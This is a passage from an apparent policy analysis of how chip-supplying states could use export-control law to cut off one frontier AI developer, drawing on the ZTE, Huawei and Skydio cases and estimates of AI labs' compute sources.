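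On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to close that route. The amendment, published as the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), added a footnote to the entries for Huawei and 114 of its foreign affiliates. A chip made outside the United States now needed an American licence if three things were true:

- A firm with the footnote had produced or developed the design, or the technology or software behind it.
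- The foundry used equipment essential to making the chip that was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The seller knew that the chip was going to a firm with the footnote.

If TSMC used American etching machines to make a chip designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, it needed a licence to deliver the chip, even if the chip contained no American parts and never entered the United States. BIS also applied the rule to any chip design that a footnoted firm produced with controlled American design software. Wafers already in production on 15 May could still be shipped until 14 September, which gave Huawei 120 days to collect its orders.

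Huawei could still buy chips that other firms had designed until BIS removed that option in August 2020. Under the wording now in force, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the listed firm need only be the purchaser, recipient or end user of the chip, or make, buy or order the equipment the chip will go into. If a supplier state copied the May version to target an AI firm, it would stop only chips of the firm's own design, and the firm could turn to Nvidia. The August version would stop Nvidia's chips too.

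Sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking who their customers are. According to Skadden's lawyers, "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts.

BIS applied the same method to chipmaking machines in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created another footnote for organisations whose chip production BIS wanted to impair. The rule covers certain foreign-made machines bound for those organisations, including machines with components, such as chips, that nobody could make without American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips. BIS exempted most shipments from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which control such exports themselves.

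A rule of November 2026 extends American control to the customers of foundries and data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed and arithmetic precision, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS has also made it harder for foundries to show that an advanced chip for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. If a supplier state replaced "companies with headquarters in China" with the name of one firm, it would have much of the wording it needed to cut that firm off from rented chips.

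Under the new BIS rule, data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials cannot seize a chip in a foreign data centre, but they can withhold the chips its operator will want later. TSMC obeys American rules in Taiwan for a similar reason, as it needs American machines, parts and software every year. A state can therefore enforce its rules on goods made abroad only to the extent that it controls supplies foreign firms will need.

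### Taiwan

Taiwan comes closest to having an American-style power over a named buyer. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (1993) makes free trade the default, but Article 11 allows restrictions for reasons that include national defence, public security and "policy". Article 13 forbids exporting strategic high-tech goods without authorisation. Exporters must also declare the intended use and end user truthfully, and may not change either without permission.

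The ministry keeps a list of organisations to which exporters may ship controlled goods only with an advance permit. According to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), it published 601 additions on 10 June 2025, including Huawei and SMIC. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) gives the new total as 10,844. The additions came mainly from the lists of the United Nations and friendly governments and covered organisations from Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Myanmar and mainland China. Taiwan has therefore mostly used its list to support other governments' decisions, and listing an American company against Washington's wishes would be a very different use.

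The text does not rule out that use, however. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (1994) exempt some exports to the United States and Japan from the permit requirement, including those of companies with an approved compliance programme. An exporter loses the exemption if the overseas trader is on the entity list or the ministry has named it specifically. This rule evidently allows for a listed buyer in the United States. The regulations do not require a vote or set a standard of evidence for adding a name.

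A Taiwanese minister who wanted to act quickly would find it easier to list one firm than to restrict trade with the whole United States. Articles 5 and 6 of the Act let the government restrict trade with a particular country, but the legislature must ratify the measure, and the government has one month to submit a ban under Article 5. The Act does not require ratification for the permit system in Article 13.

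The minister would also have to check that the firm's chips are on the list of controlled goods. According to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, Taiwan adopted the EU's list of dual-use goods in 2009 and adds items of its own. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry opened a 60-day preview of 18 additions in November 2025, including advanced chipmaking equipment. It could presumably add AI processors in the same way. The ministry has also been willing to restrict chip exports over a diplomatic dispute. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (2025) describes its decision to require prior approval for exports of 47 products to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's offices there.

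Exporters who break the rules face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly $100,000), according to Global Sanctions. The fine would be negligible for TSMC, but the possibility of prison for a manager would be a stronger deterrent.

### The Netherlands and the European Union

Dutch officials license ASML's exports under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation. EUV machines are on the EU's common list of controlled goods, so ASML needs a licence to send one to Taiwan. An EU-wide general licence covers most listed goods going to the United States, and the Dutch government would have to exclude a shipment from that licence before refusing it. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The Dutch rule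 applies to every destination outside the EU.

The grounds for refusing a licence are fairly broad. National authorities must weigh their foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. When the Dutch trade minister announced the 2023 controls, she also cited the need to avoid unwanted dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. A minister could fairly easily treat a dangerous AI project as a matter of foreign and security policy. ASML could object to the refusal and then go to court, where judges usually give ministers wide latitude on security but expect reasons and evidence. The target firm, several sales removed from ASML, might have trouble showing standing to sue.

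The Dutch government has no equivalent of the Entity List for firms in friendly countries. A licence decision covers a particular export to a particular recipient, and lithography machines go to chipmakers. The government could therefore lawfully refuse machines to Intel or TSMC far more easily than it could target one of their customers.

The EU can sanction a named firm if its member governments agree unanimously in the Council. The Council can freeze the firm's assets and forbid anyone in the EU to make funds or economic resources available to it, directly or indirectly, or it can ban only certain exports. The EU's measures against Russia, for example, set tighter limits on dual-use goods for listed organisations, some of them in China and other third countries. No existing EU sanctions regime covers dangerous AI development. The nearest is probably the one for cyberattacks, which would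 fit only a firm responsible for an attack or an attempted one. For anything else, the 27 governments would have to agree unanimously to create a new regime.

A firm under EU sanctions can ask the EU's courts to annul its listing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2013, in the case of the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi, that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons for a listing has enough factual support. An AI firm with good lawyers would challenge the evidence that its models are dangerous, much of which might come from classified sources or from the firm itself. American officials face no comparable test when they list a company.

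The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is poorly suited to the opening case. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or a member state. A private company's behaviour does not qualify, and the EU can target particular companies in its response only if they have links to the coercing government. However, the instrument could protect the Netherlands after a cut-off. If the United States responded to a Dutch ban with tariffs, the Council could decide by qualified majority that this was coercion. The Commission's examination and the Council's decision could together take about six months, after which the EU could impose countermeasures, including export restrictions.

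### Japan and South Korea

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to export goods that could endanger international peace and security. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry decides which goods and destinations this covers. In July 2023 it added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls for all destinations, with simpler licences for exports to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The ministry could withdraw the simpler licences and examine each shipment.

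Japan also publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Listing only means that a Japanese exporter must apply for a licence to sell to the organisation, unless the goods clearly will not be used for such weapons. These controls largely exempt exports to trusted countries such as the United States, though since October 2025 the ministry has been able to require a licence for such exports when it suspects diversion. An American AI firm does not fit the list's criteria unless its models count as help with weapons of this kind.

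The Act contains a broader power for emergencies. If the cabinet decides that Japan's own peace and security especially require it, the government can restrict trade without waiting for the United Nations or allied countries. It must seek parliament's approval within 20 days. Japan has used this power against North Korea, but using it against an American company would be extraordinary.

The stated purpose of an export law can also limit how a government uses it. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that the Japanese government had acted unlawfully when it refused, for Cold War security reasons, to let exhibitors send certain goods to China, because the law then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The court awarded no damages, and parliament later wrote international peace and security into the Act. An exporter could make a similar argument today if the ministry used weapons controls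 to punish an AI firm for its market power.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act is similar in outline. The trade ministry licenses strategic goods to protect international peace and national security, and it can require a licence for unlisted goods that might be used in weapons. The list follows those of the international control regimes, which have not covered high-bandwidth memory as such, so Seoul would probably have to add this memory to the list before it could refuse a licence. Another article lets the minister restrict trade in special circumstances, such as war, unfair treatment of South Korean trade or international cooperation for peace. International cooperation for peace would be the most natural basis for a joint ban with other supplier states.

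All the supplier states would also face the objection that World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans. The rules allow exceptions to protect essential security interests. The United States has long argued that each government judges those interests for itself, so it would be in a weak position to complain.

### Could a Dutch licence bind TSMC's customers?

If ASML applied for a licence to ship an EUV machine to TSMC, the Dutch government could approve the sale but ask TSMC to promise in writing not to use the machine to make chips for one named AI firm. EU law lets officials attach conditions to a licence, including a signed statement of end use.

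This would stretch the usual idea of an end user, because TSMC uses the machine and the AI firm uses only the chips made with it. Since March 2024 the EU has taken a smaller step by requiring exporters of certain sensitive goods to prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. But that clause applies to the exported goods themselves, while a clause about chips would have to apply to what a machine produces, even after it has passed through a designer and perhaps a cloud company, as the American rules do.

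The promise would also cover only the new machine. TSMC could still print the target firm's wafers on the many machines it already has, which were delivered under licences without such a clause. Dutch officials could make the next licence conditional on a wider promise covering every ASML machine that TSMC owns. TSMC might agree in order to protect future deliveries, but the old licences would not oblige it to.

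If TSMC broke its word, the Dutch authorities could do little in Taiwan. They have no right to inspect a factory there, and a chip that goes from Tainan to Arizona is not an export from the EU. ASML could be criminally liable under Dutch law if it had lied or knowingly helped, but it has no obvious way of knowing whose design a wafer carries. The Dutch government could revoke unused licences, refuse new ones and hold back spare parts and software that need a licence. The US government relies on the same kind of threat, but the US also claims legal authority over the chip itself, so TSMC commits an offence under American law each time it ships one without a licence. Dutch law has no foreign direct product rule, and the EU has objected for decades to American laws that reach into other countries.

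Taiwan could enforce the promise locally through its own regulations. Under Article 14, an importer that wants to change the end use or end user on its import certificate needs permission from the Taiwanese authority that issued it. It must also submit approval from the exporting country's government or the original exporter. If the certificate for an EUV machine stated that TSMC would not use it for the target firm, then making that firm's chips with it would arguably be a change of use, and TSMC would need consent from the Dutch government or ASML. Taiwanese officials might well not read the article this way, since it seems to have been written for the resale of goods.

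A Taiwanese government willing to enforce such a clause could more simply put the firm on its own entity list. The Dutch licence would be most useful if Taiwan's government wanted to go along with a cut-off without ordering one. TSMC could then refuse the firm's orders, citing the terms on which TSMC had bought its machines, and Taiwanese ministers could tell Washington that the Dutch had set the condition.

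## What happened to firms that were cut off: Huawei, ZTE and Skydio

Governments have used powers like these against single firms before, and three cases show what a cut-off can do. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and ZTE accepted Washington's terms by early June. Washington cut off Huawei in stages from 2019. Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in one year but conceded nothing. In 2024 China cut off Skydio, an American drone maker. Skydio ran short of batteries for months, but it said it would keep supporting its customer in Taiwan, and it found other suppliers.

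### ZTE: three months without American parts

For years ZTE violated the US embargo on Iran by building telecoms networks there with American equipment, and it broke sanctions hundreds of times by shipping equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE kept to the terms.

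ZTE broke them within months. It had told American officials in two letters that it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE had paid those employees bonuses. The company corrected its statements only after officials asked for a status report in February 2018, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018.

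The order stopped American companies from selling ZTE even off-the-shelf components and commercial software. ZTE's phones ran on American chips and Google's Android system, and its fibre-optic networks used American components (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018). On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (quoted in Meyer, 2018).

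ZTE could replace some of what it had lost. The Taiwanese company MediaTek got its government's permission that May to keep selling phone processors to ZTE. But a phone or a base station needs hundreds of parts, and one missing part is enough to stop the assembly line. American companies made so many of these parts that Washington could stop ZTE without a monopoly on any one of them.

The way out came from the White House. On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. The two governments were then negotiating over trade, and Chinese officials had raised the ban in the talks. By early June ZTE had agreed to the following terms:

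- It would pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which BIS could take if ZTE broke the agreement.
- It would replace its entire board and senior leadership.
- For ten years it would pay for a team of compliance monitors chosen by BIS and answerable to BIS.
- BIS would hold a new ten-year denial order in suspension and could activate it if ZTE committed further violations.

Kelleher's *ZTE, Trump, and China* (2018) reports that ZTE also agreed to American inspections of its plants. Before the settlement took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued limited permissions to support the ZTE networks and phones that telecoms operators already used, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began.

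ZTE's revenue fell by 21.4 per cent to 85.5 billion yuan in 2018 (Reuters, 2019), and the company went from a profit of 4.57 billion yuan in 2017 to a loss of about 7 billion. That loss was roughly the size of the $1 billion penalty, so most of it came from the settlement rather than from the months without parts. When ZTE's shares resumed trading in June 2018 after a two-month suspension, they fell by about 42 per cent in a day. But the business restarted quickly once it could buy parts again. Jiang (2019), in *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound*, reports a profit of 276 million yuan for the last quarter of 2018, and ZTE (2019) estimated a profit of at least 800 million for the first quarter of 2019.

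ZTE yielded because settling cost less than staying cut off. In the earlier condition for obeying, (p − q) × L > C, p was close to 1 because ZTE was already cut off. Kelleher gives ZTE's market value in March 2018 as $24 billion. If L is that value and C is the $1.4 billion settlement, ZTE had reason to settle if doing so lowered the probability of a lasting ban by more than about 6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the cost of the monitors and the value ZTE would have kept in a liquidation, but the conclusion holds even if C is three times as large.

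The terms also kept q, the chance of a cut-off even if ZTE obeyed, low. BIS promised to lift the ban once ZTE had paid the money and filled the escrow account, which ZTE could do within weeks and BIS could easily verify. The original April order had imposed a seven-year ban as punishment, and ZTE could do nothing to shorten it. Washington got its concessions only after it offered to lift the ban in return.

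Congress nearly reversed that offer. Senators from both parties objected that ZTE was a security threat, and the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the penalties. Congress dropped the provision from the final law and instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment. If one legislature could nearly reverse a settlement, a coalition of several supplier states would have more trouble assuring an AI firm that complying would restore its chip supply.

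The Commerce Department said the settlement was meant "to modify ZTE's behavior", so this was coercion in the strict sense. It is also the closest precedent for making a technology firm admit outside inspectors. But the monitors only checked whether ZTE was obeying export law, which mostly involved records and shipments. Inspectors at an AI firm would need to understand unreleased models and see some of the firm's most valuable secrets, so the firm would resist them more.

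### Huawei: seven years on the Entity List

Huawei was a much larger target. Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019) puts its 2018 revenue at 721.2 billion yuan, up 19.5 per cent on the year before and more than eight times ZTE's. It was the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment and its second- or third-largest maker of phones, and it designed many of its own chips.

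The US government never told Huawei what it would have to do to get off the Entity List. American prosecutors had charged the company with bank fraud and violating sanctions on Iran, and officials also feared that China could spy through its networks. President Trump suggested in 2019 that a trade deal might cover Huawei, but it did not. In September 2021 a deal with prosecutors allowed Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, to go home after almost three years of detention in Canada, but the company stayed on the list. Huawei therefore had good reason to think that q was close to 1 and that no concession would restore its supplies, so its money was better spent on replacing them.

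The listing of May 2019 did limited damage, because TSMC could still make Huawei's processors. The American memory maker Micron stopped its shipments to Huawei but resumed some within weeks, after its lawyers had studied the rules. The Commerce Department also issued a temporary licence that let American suppliers support existing Huawei networks and phones. It did so partly to help rural American phone companies that used Huawei's equipment, and it kept renewing the licence until August 2020. Huawei's largest immediate loss was Google's apps, without which its new phones sold poorly outside China. Its revenue still rose by 19 per cent in 2019.

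Huawei used the delay to stockpile. Its inventories were worth 167.4 billion yuan at the end of 2019, 73 per cent more than a year earlier.

After BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and delivered the last wafers by mid-September. Huawei provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took up the capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by a quarter in 2020. In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that the next generation of Huawei's best phone processor would probably be the last.

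US officials still allowed some sales to Huawei. Documents that Congress released in 2021 show that they approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Qualcomm, for example, could sell Huawei phone chips for 4G networks but not for 5G, so Huawei stayed in the phone business with products that fewer people wanted.

| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Main event |
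|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | Last full year before the listing |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | Entity List, May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | TSMC's deliveries end, September; sale of Honor, November |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | First full year without TSMC or Honor |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | First phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, August |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | |
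| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% | |

The fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021 overstates what the loss of chips did to its remaining business. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen. Press reports at the time put Honor's annual revenue at around 90 billion yuan. If that is right, the sale accounts for about a third of the 255 billion yuan drop in Huawei's revenue in 2021. Without Honor, Huawei's revenue in 2020 would have been about 801 billion yuan, and the fall to 636.8 billion would have been about 21 per cent instead of 29.

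That 21 per cent still includes some losses that had little to do with chips. Huawei's sales to telecoms operators fell by about 7 per cent in 2021, partly, the company said, because China had finished much of its 5G construction the year before.

Huawei sold Honor because of the sanctions. Under new owners, Honor bought American chips again, so its phones and most of its jobs survived. The sale therefore counts toward how much the sanctions shrank Huawei, but not toward how much production they destroyed. States that mainly want an AI firm to be smaller might be satisfied if it sold a division to a buyer who could still get chips. If they are worried about what that division does, they would gain little from the sale unless the new owner ran it differently.

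The sale also makes Huawei's profits misleading. Its net profit rose about 76 per cent in 2021, to 113.7 billion yuan, largely because it had sold Honor and a server business. Profit fell to 35.6 billion yuan in 2022.

Huawei's recovery depended on SMIC. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines using a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had needed almost three years after TSMC's last deliveries to put a comparable phone on sale, and the chip was still about two generations behind the best. SMIC and Huawei also had a great deal of help. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American chipmakers' group, warned in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state funding to build a network of chip factories. Huawei also increased its own research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 (14 per cent of revenue) to almost 180 billion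 in 2024 (21 per cent).

Huawei's Ascend AI processors have followed a similar path. TSMC made the first ones, and Huawei later relied on SMIC, supplemented by chips that TSMC had made for an intermediary. On 30 November 2026 Huawei began selling foreign customers access to clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, and that each 960 chip has about twice the performance of its predecessor.

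Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). American export controls helped Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best products out of the country. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei's chips as still behind Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking very large numbers of them, which takes more chips and more electricity for the same work. But Huawei has admitted that its chip supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

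The campaign against Huawei produced no change in conduct that Washington could point to, but it was more successful at holding the company back. If Huawei's revenue had grown since 2018 at just half that year's rate, it would have reached about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2025, more than 50% above the actual figure, though a company of that size might well have slowed down anyway. But the campaign also gave SMIC a large customer with a strong reason to help it improve, and gave the Chinese government a reason to fund the work.

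### Skydio: an American firm as the target

Skydio makes drones in California for armies, police forces and utilities. On 11 October 2024 China sanctioned it for selling drones to Taiwan, where its only customer was the National Fire Agency. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China, but it still bought all its batteries from Dongguan Poweramp, a subsidiary of Japan's TDK with a plant in southern China. DroneXL (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese authorities ordered the plant to cut all ties with Skydio. According to the Kyiv Post's account of the same report, officials also visited Skydio's suppliers to tell them to stop supplying it.

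The supplier's Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio, because the factory and its managers were in China. Foreign ownership would likewise not protect customers of Micron's American-owned plant in Hiroshima from the Japanese government, or customers of ASML's Dutch-owned plant in San Diego from the US government.

Within three weeks of the sanctions, Skydio was rationing customers to one battery per drone. This inconvenienced crews who needed to keep a drone in the air, since they normally swap in a charged battery when the first runs down. Chief executive Adam Bry explained the decision in a public letter to customers, *China's Sanctions on Skydio*. He wrote that the company had a substantial stock and was already developing other suppliers, but expected none of them to deliver before the spring of 2025. To compensate customers, Skydio extended their software licences and warranties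 until it could send the missing batteries.

Skydio could easily have paid more for batteries, which are a small part of the cost of a drone that sells for about $15,000, but it needed time to find another manufacturer and test the new batteries. Skydio's batteries also run their own software, and DroneXL (2025) describes a safety update after which drones would not fly with any battery that hadn't been updated. Customers could therefore hardly buy a replacement from another brand.

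Skydio was still rationing batteries in late February 2025, more than four months after the sanctions. By early May it had delivered hundreds of drones to a US Army unit, according to AviationPros' *Skydio Delivers First sUAS Systems to U.S. Army* (2025). This suggests the shortage was easing roughly on the schedule Bry had given, although Skydio could also have filled that order while still supplying only one battery per drone. In March 2026 the Army ordered over 2,500 more drones for more than $52 million, according to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*. A month later Skydio (2026) announced that investors had valued it at $4.4 billion and that it had built a supply chain independent of China.

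Bry made a narrower claim in a June 2026 interview. He said Skydio had resolved its dependence on Chinese batteries and that all its direct suppliers were now outside China, but that he could not vouch for those companies' own suppliers. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) quotes him as saying anyone who claims to have no Chinese content "is deluding themselves". An AI firm trying to end its dependence on a supplier state would face the same difficulty, even if its chips were made in Arizona.

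If Beijing wanted Skydio to stop selling to Taiwan, complying would have meant giving up little direct revenue, since a single fire service cannot have accounted for much of Skydio's sales. But Bry wrote that the company was proud to support Taiwan and was "undeterred". Complying would have cost Skydio far more than the Taiwanese sales, because it sells to the American military and police as an alternative to Chinese drones, and those customers would have had little use for a supplier that took orders from Beijing. The harm from losing its suppliers was also limited, since Skydio had stock in hand and new suppliers on the way. Bry also told customers that China was trying to eliminate the leading American drone company. If he believed that, he had no reason to expect a concession to bring lasting relief.

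An American AI firm that gave in to foreign states would have a similar problem with its customers at home. The Netherlands and Japan are allies, so obeying them would look less disloyal than obeying China. But a firm that sells to the Pentagon could still lose business if it let foreign governments decide which models it may train.

### Average losses, for targets and for their suppliers

These three well-known cases could easily be unusual. In *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), the economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema measured what sanctions did to a much larger group, the Russian companies that the United States and the European Union targeted after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

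Ahn and Ludema compared the change in sanctioned firms with the change in similar firms that had escaped sanctions. A collapse in the price of oil was hurting the Russian economy at the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison of each firm would have overstated the sanctions' effect. Relative to their unsanctioned peers, the sanctioned firms lost on average about a quarter of their revenue, more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees.

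The sanctioned Russian firms' loss of revenue is close to what ZTE and Huawei suffered in their worst years. But most of the sanctions on the Russian firms froze assets, cut off finance or forbade Westerners to deal with them, whereas ZTE and Huawei lost physical inputs. Comparing sanctioned firms with their peers can also mislead if the sanctions affected the peers. If an unsanctioned Russian firm took over a sanctioned rival's customers, its gain would make the comparison overstate the damage to the Russian economy.

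Ahn and Ludema found that sanctioned companies the Russian government regarded as strategic did considerably better than other sanctioned companies. They attribute this to "shielding", in which a government uses contracts, loans or subsidies to protect the firms it values most. The sanctions then cost the government money but do less harm to the firm. China did much the same for Huawei. The American government would very likely regard a frontier AI company as strategic, and it can afford to spend much more on protecting one than Russia could.

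Export restrictions also hurt the suppliers. Economists often measure the loss with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change predicted from the whole market's movement. By one such estimate, American suppliers' returns fell by 2.2 percentage points when Washington restricted exports to their Chinese customers. For a supplier worth $500 billion, that would be a loss of $11 billion. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, puts the total loss to affected American suppliers at $130 billion in market value. It also finds that those suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't name.

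These figures probably overstate what ASML or TSMC would lose by giving up one AI firm in late 2026, because other buyers are waiting for everything they make. TSMC replaced Huawei's orders within months in 2020, when chips were less scarce than they are now. Investors might worry more about the consequences, such as American retaliation or customers deciding that an Asian or European supplier was no longer safe to depend on. The finding about customers that nobody had named suggests that a ban on one American AI company could also affect firms the coalition had no dispute with, if TSMC grew nervous about serving American AI companies in general.

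### How a frontier AI firm differs from these targets

ZTE and Skydio needed new parts every week for the products they sold. An AI firm can still serve its customers, and even train new models, on the data centres it already has. A cut-off would therefore not stop its main operations as quickly as the denial order stopped ZTE's, which took 24 days.

The early harm would probably be to the firm's competitive position. Competitors that kept receiving newer chips could train larger models and serve more customers at a lower price. Investors could react long before that happens, as they did when ZTE's shares resumed trading. An AI firm that pays for data centres with borrowed money or new shares might therefore run into financial trouble well before its old chips became inadequate, though none of the three cases tests this properly.

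The demand would also be more expensive to meet. ZTE had to pay a fine, admit monitors and lose its managers, but it could go on selling the same phones and networks. A firm told to stop training its most advanced models would be giving up the product its future depends on. Suppose the firm is worth $500 billion and expects to lose half of that if it obeys and three-fifths if it is cut off. Being cut off would cost it only $50 billion more than obeying, so it would refuse unless it was nearly certain that refusing would lead to a cut-off and that obeying would prevent one. A demand to admit inspectors or delay a release would be much easier to enforce than a demand to stop training.

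ZTE had also admitted breaking American law and signed a settlement that set out the penalty for lying, which made its guilt hard to dispute and the ban easier to defend. The AI firm in the opening case may have broken no law in any supplier state. The supplier states could try to copy the arrangement by asking the firm to sign safety commitments in return for access to their markets or chips, with a suspended ban that would take effect if it broke them. They would have to do so before a crisis, while the firm still saw some benefit in signing.

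Washington would also have much more power to retaliate on a firm's behalf than Beijing had in 2018. China's influence in the trade talks helped get the US ban on ZTE lifted, even though the United States controlled the parts ZTE needed. The United States supplies the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea with chipmaking equipment, weapons and protection.

The firm would also have better substitutes at home than Huawei did. Huawei had to wait while SMIC, without EUV machines, learned a process that TSMC had introduced years earlier. An American firm could turn to Intel for chips and Micron for memory. But Huawei had its own chip designers, a large protected home market and other businesses that brought in money while it waited. A company that sells only AI has fewer ways to earn money while it falls behind.

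Finally, an AI firm could retaliate directly against the states that cut it off. Their ministries, banks and hospitals may rely on its models, and the firm can withdraw a model far faster than ZTE could have removed a telecoms network, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. American officials kept ZTE's and Huawei's networks running with temporary licences, which worked because the networks needed only spare parts and maintenance that American law controlled. A supplier state could not keep a foreign firm's AI service running with a licence. Unless it had other models ready, its own users could lose their service long before the firm ran short of chips.

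## Reaching one firm through a shared supply chain

A supplier state can reach an AI developer only through companies that also serve the developer's competitors. The number of companies between them depends on how the developer gets its computing power, since some of the largest developers own hardly any chips and instead rent computing power from cloud companies.

### Where AI developers get their computing power

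The figures below are the research institute Epoch AI's central estimates of the computing power available to the five largest American developers in December 2025. They come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are given in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mostly Nvidia chips, rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
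| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google's data centres, which mostly use Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta's data centres, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Its own data centres in Memphis |

Some of these estimates are rough. DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. The totals have also grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

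Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that rents its computing power. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held Amazon's Trainium AI chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic's use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a deal for several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, two data centres in Memphis. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

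A minister in Taipei would find little trace of Anthropic in TSMC's order book, where the customers are Nvidia, Amazon and Broadcom, the American company that helps Google turn its designs into finished chips. Public documents give more away. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that Broadcom named Anthropic as the user of that capacity in a securities filing. But Google could get around a ban on those particular chips by keeping them for its own work and giving Anthropic older ones. It has plenty to swap, since it holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

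A developer with its own chip design is much easier to single out. In June 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for inference, or running finished models for users (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, and TSMC makes it. The electronics manufacturer Celestica helps build it into racks, which Microsoft and other partners will house. Taiwanese officials could therefore ask TSMC to stop making Jalapeño, and TSMC would know exactly which wafers they meant.

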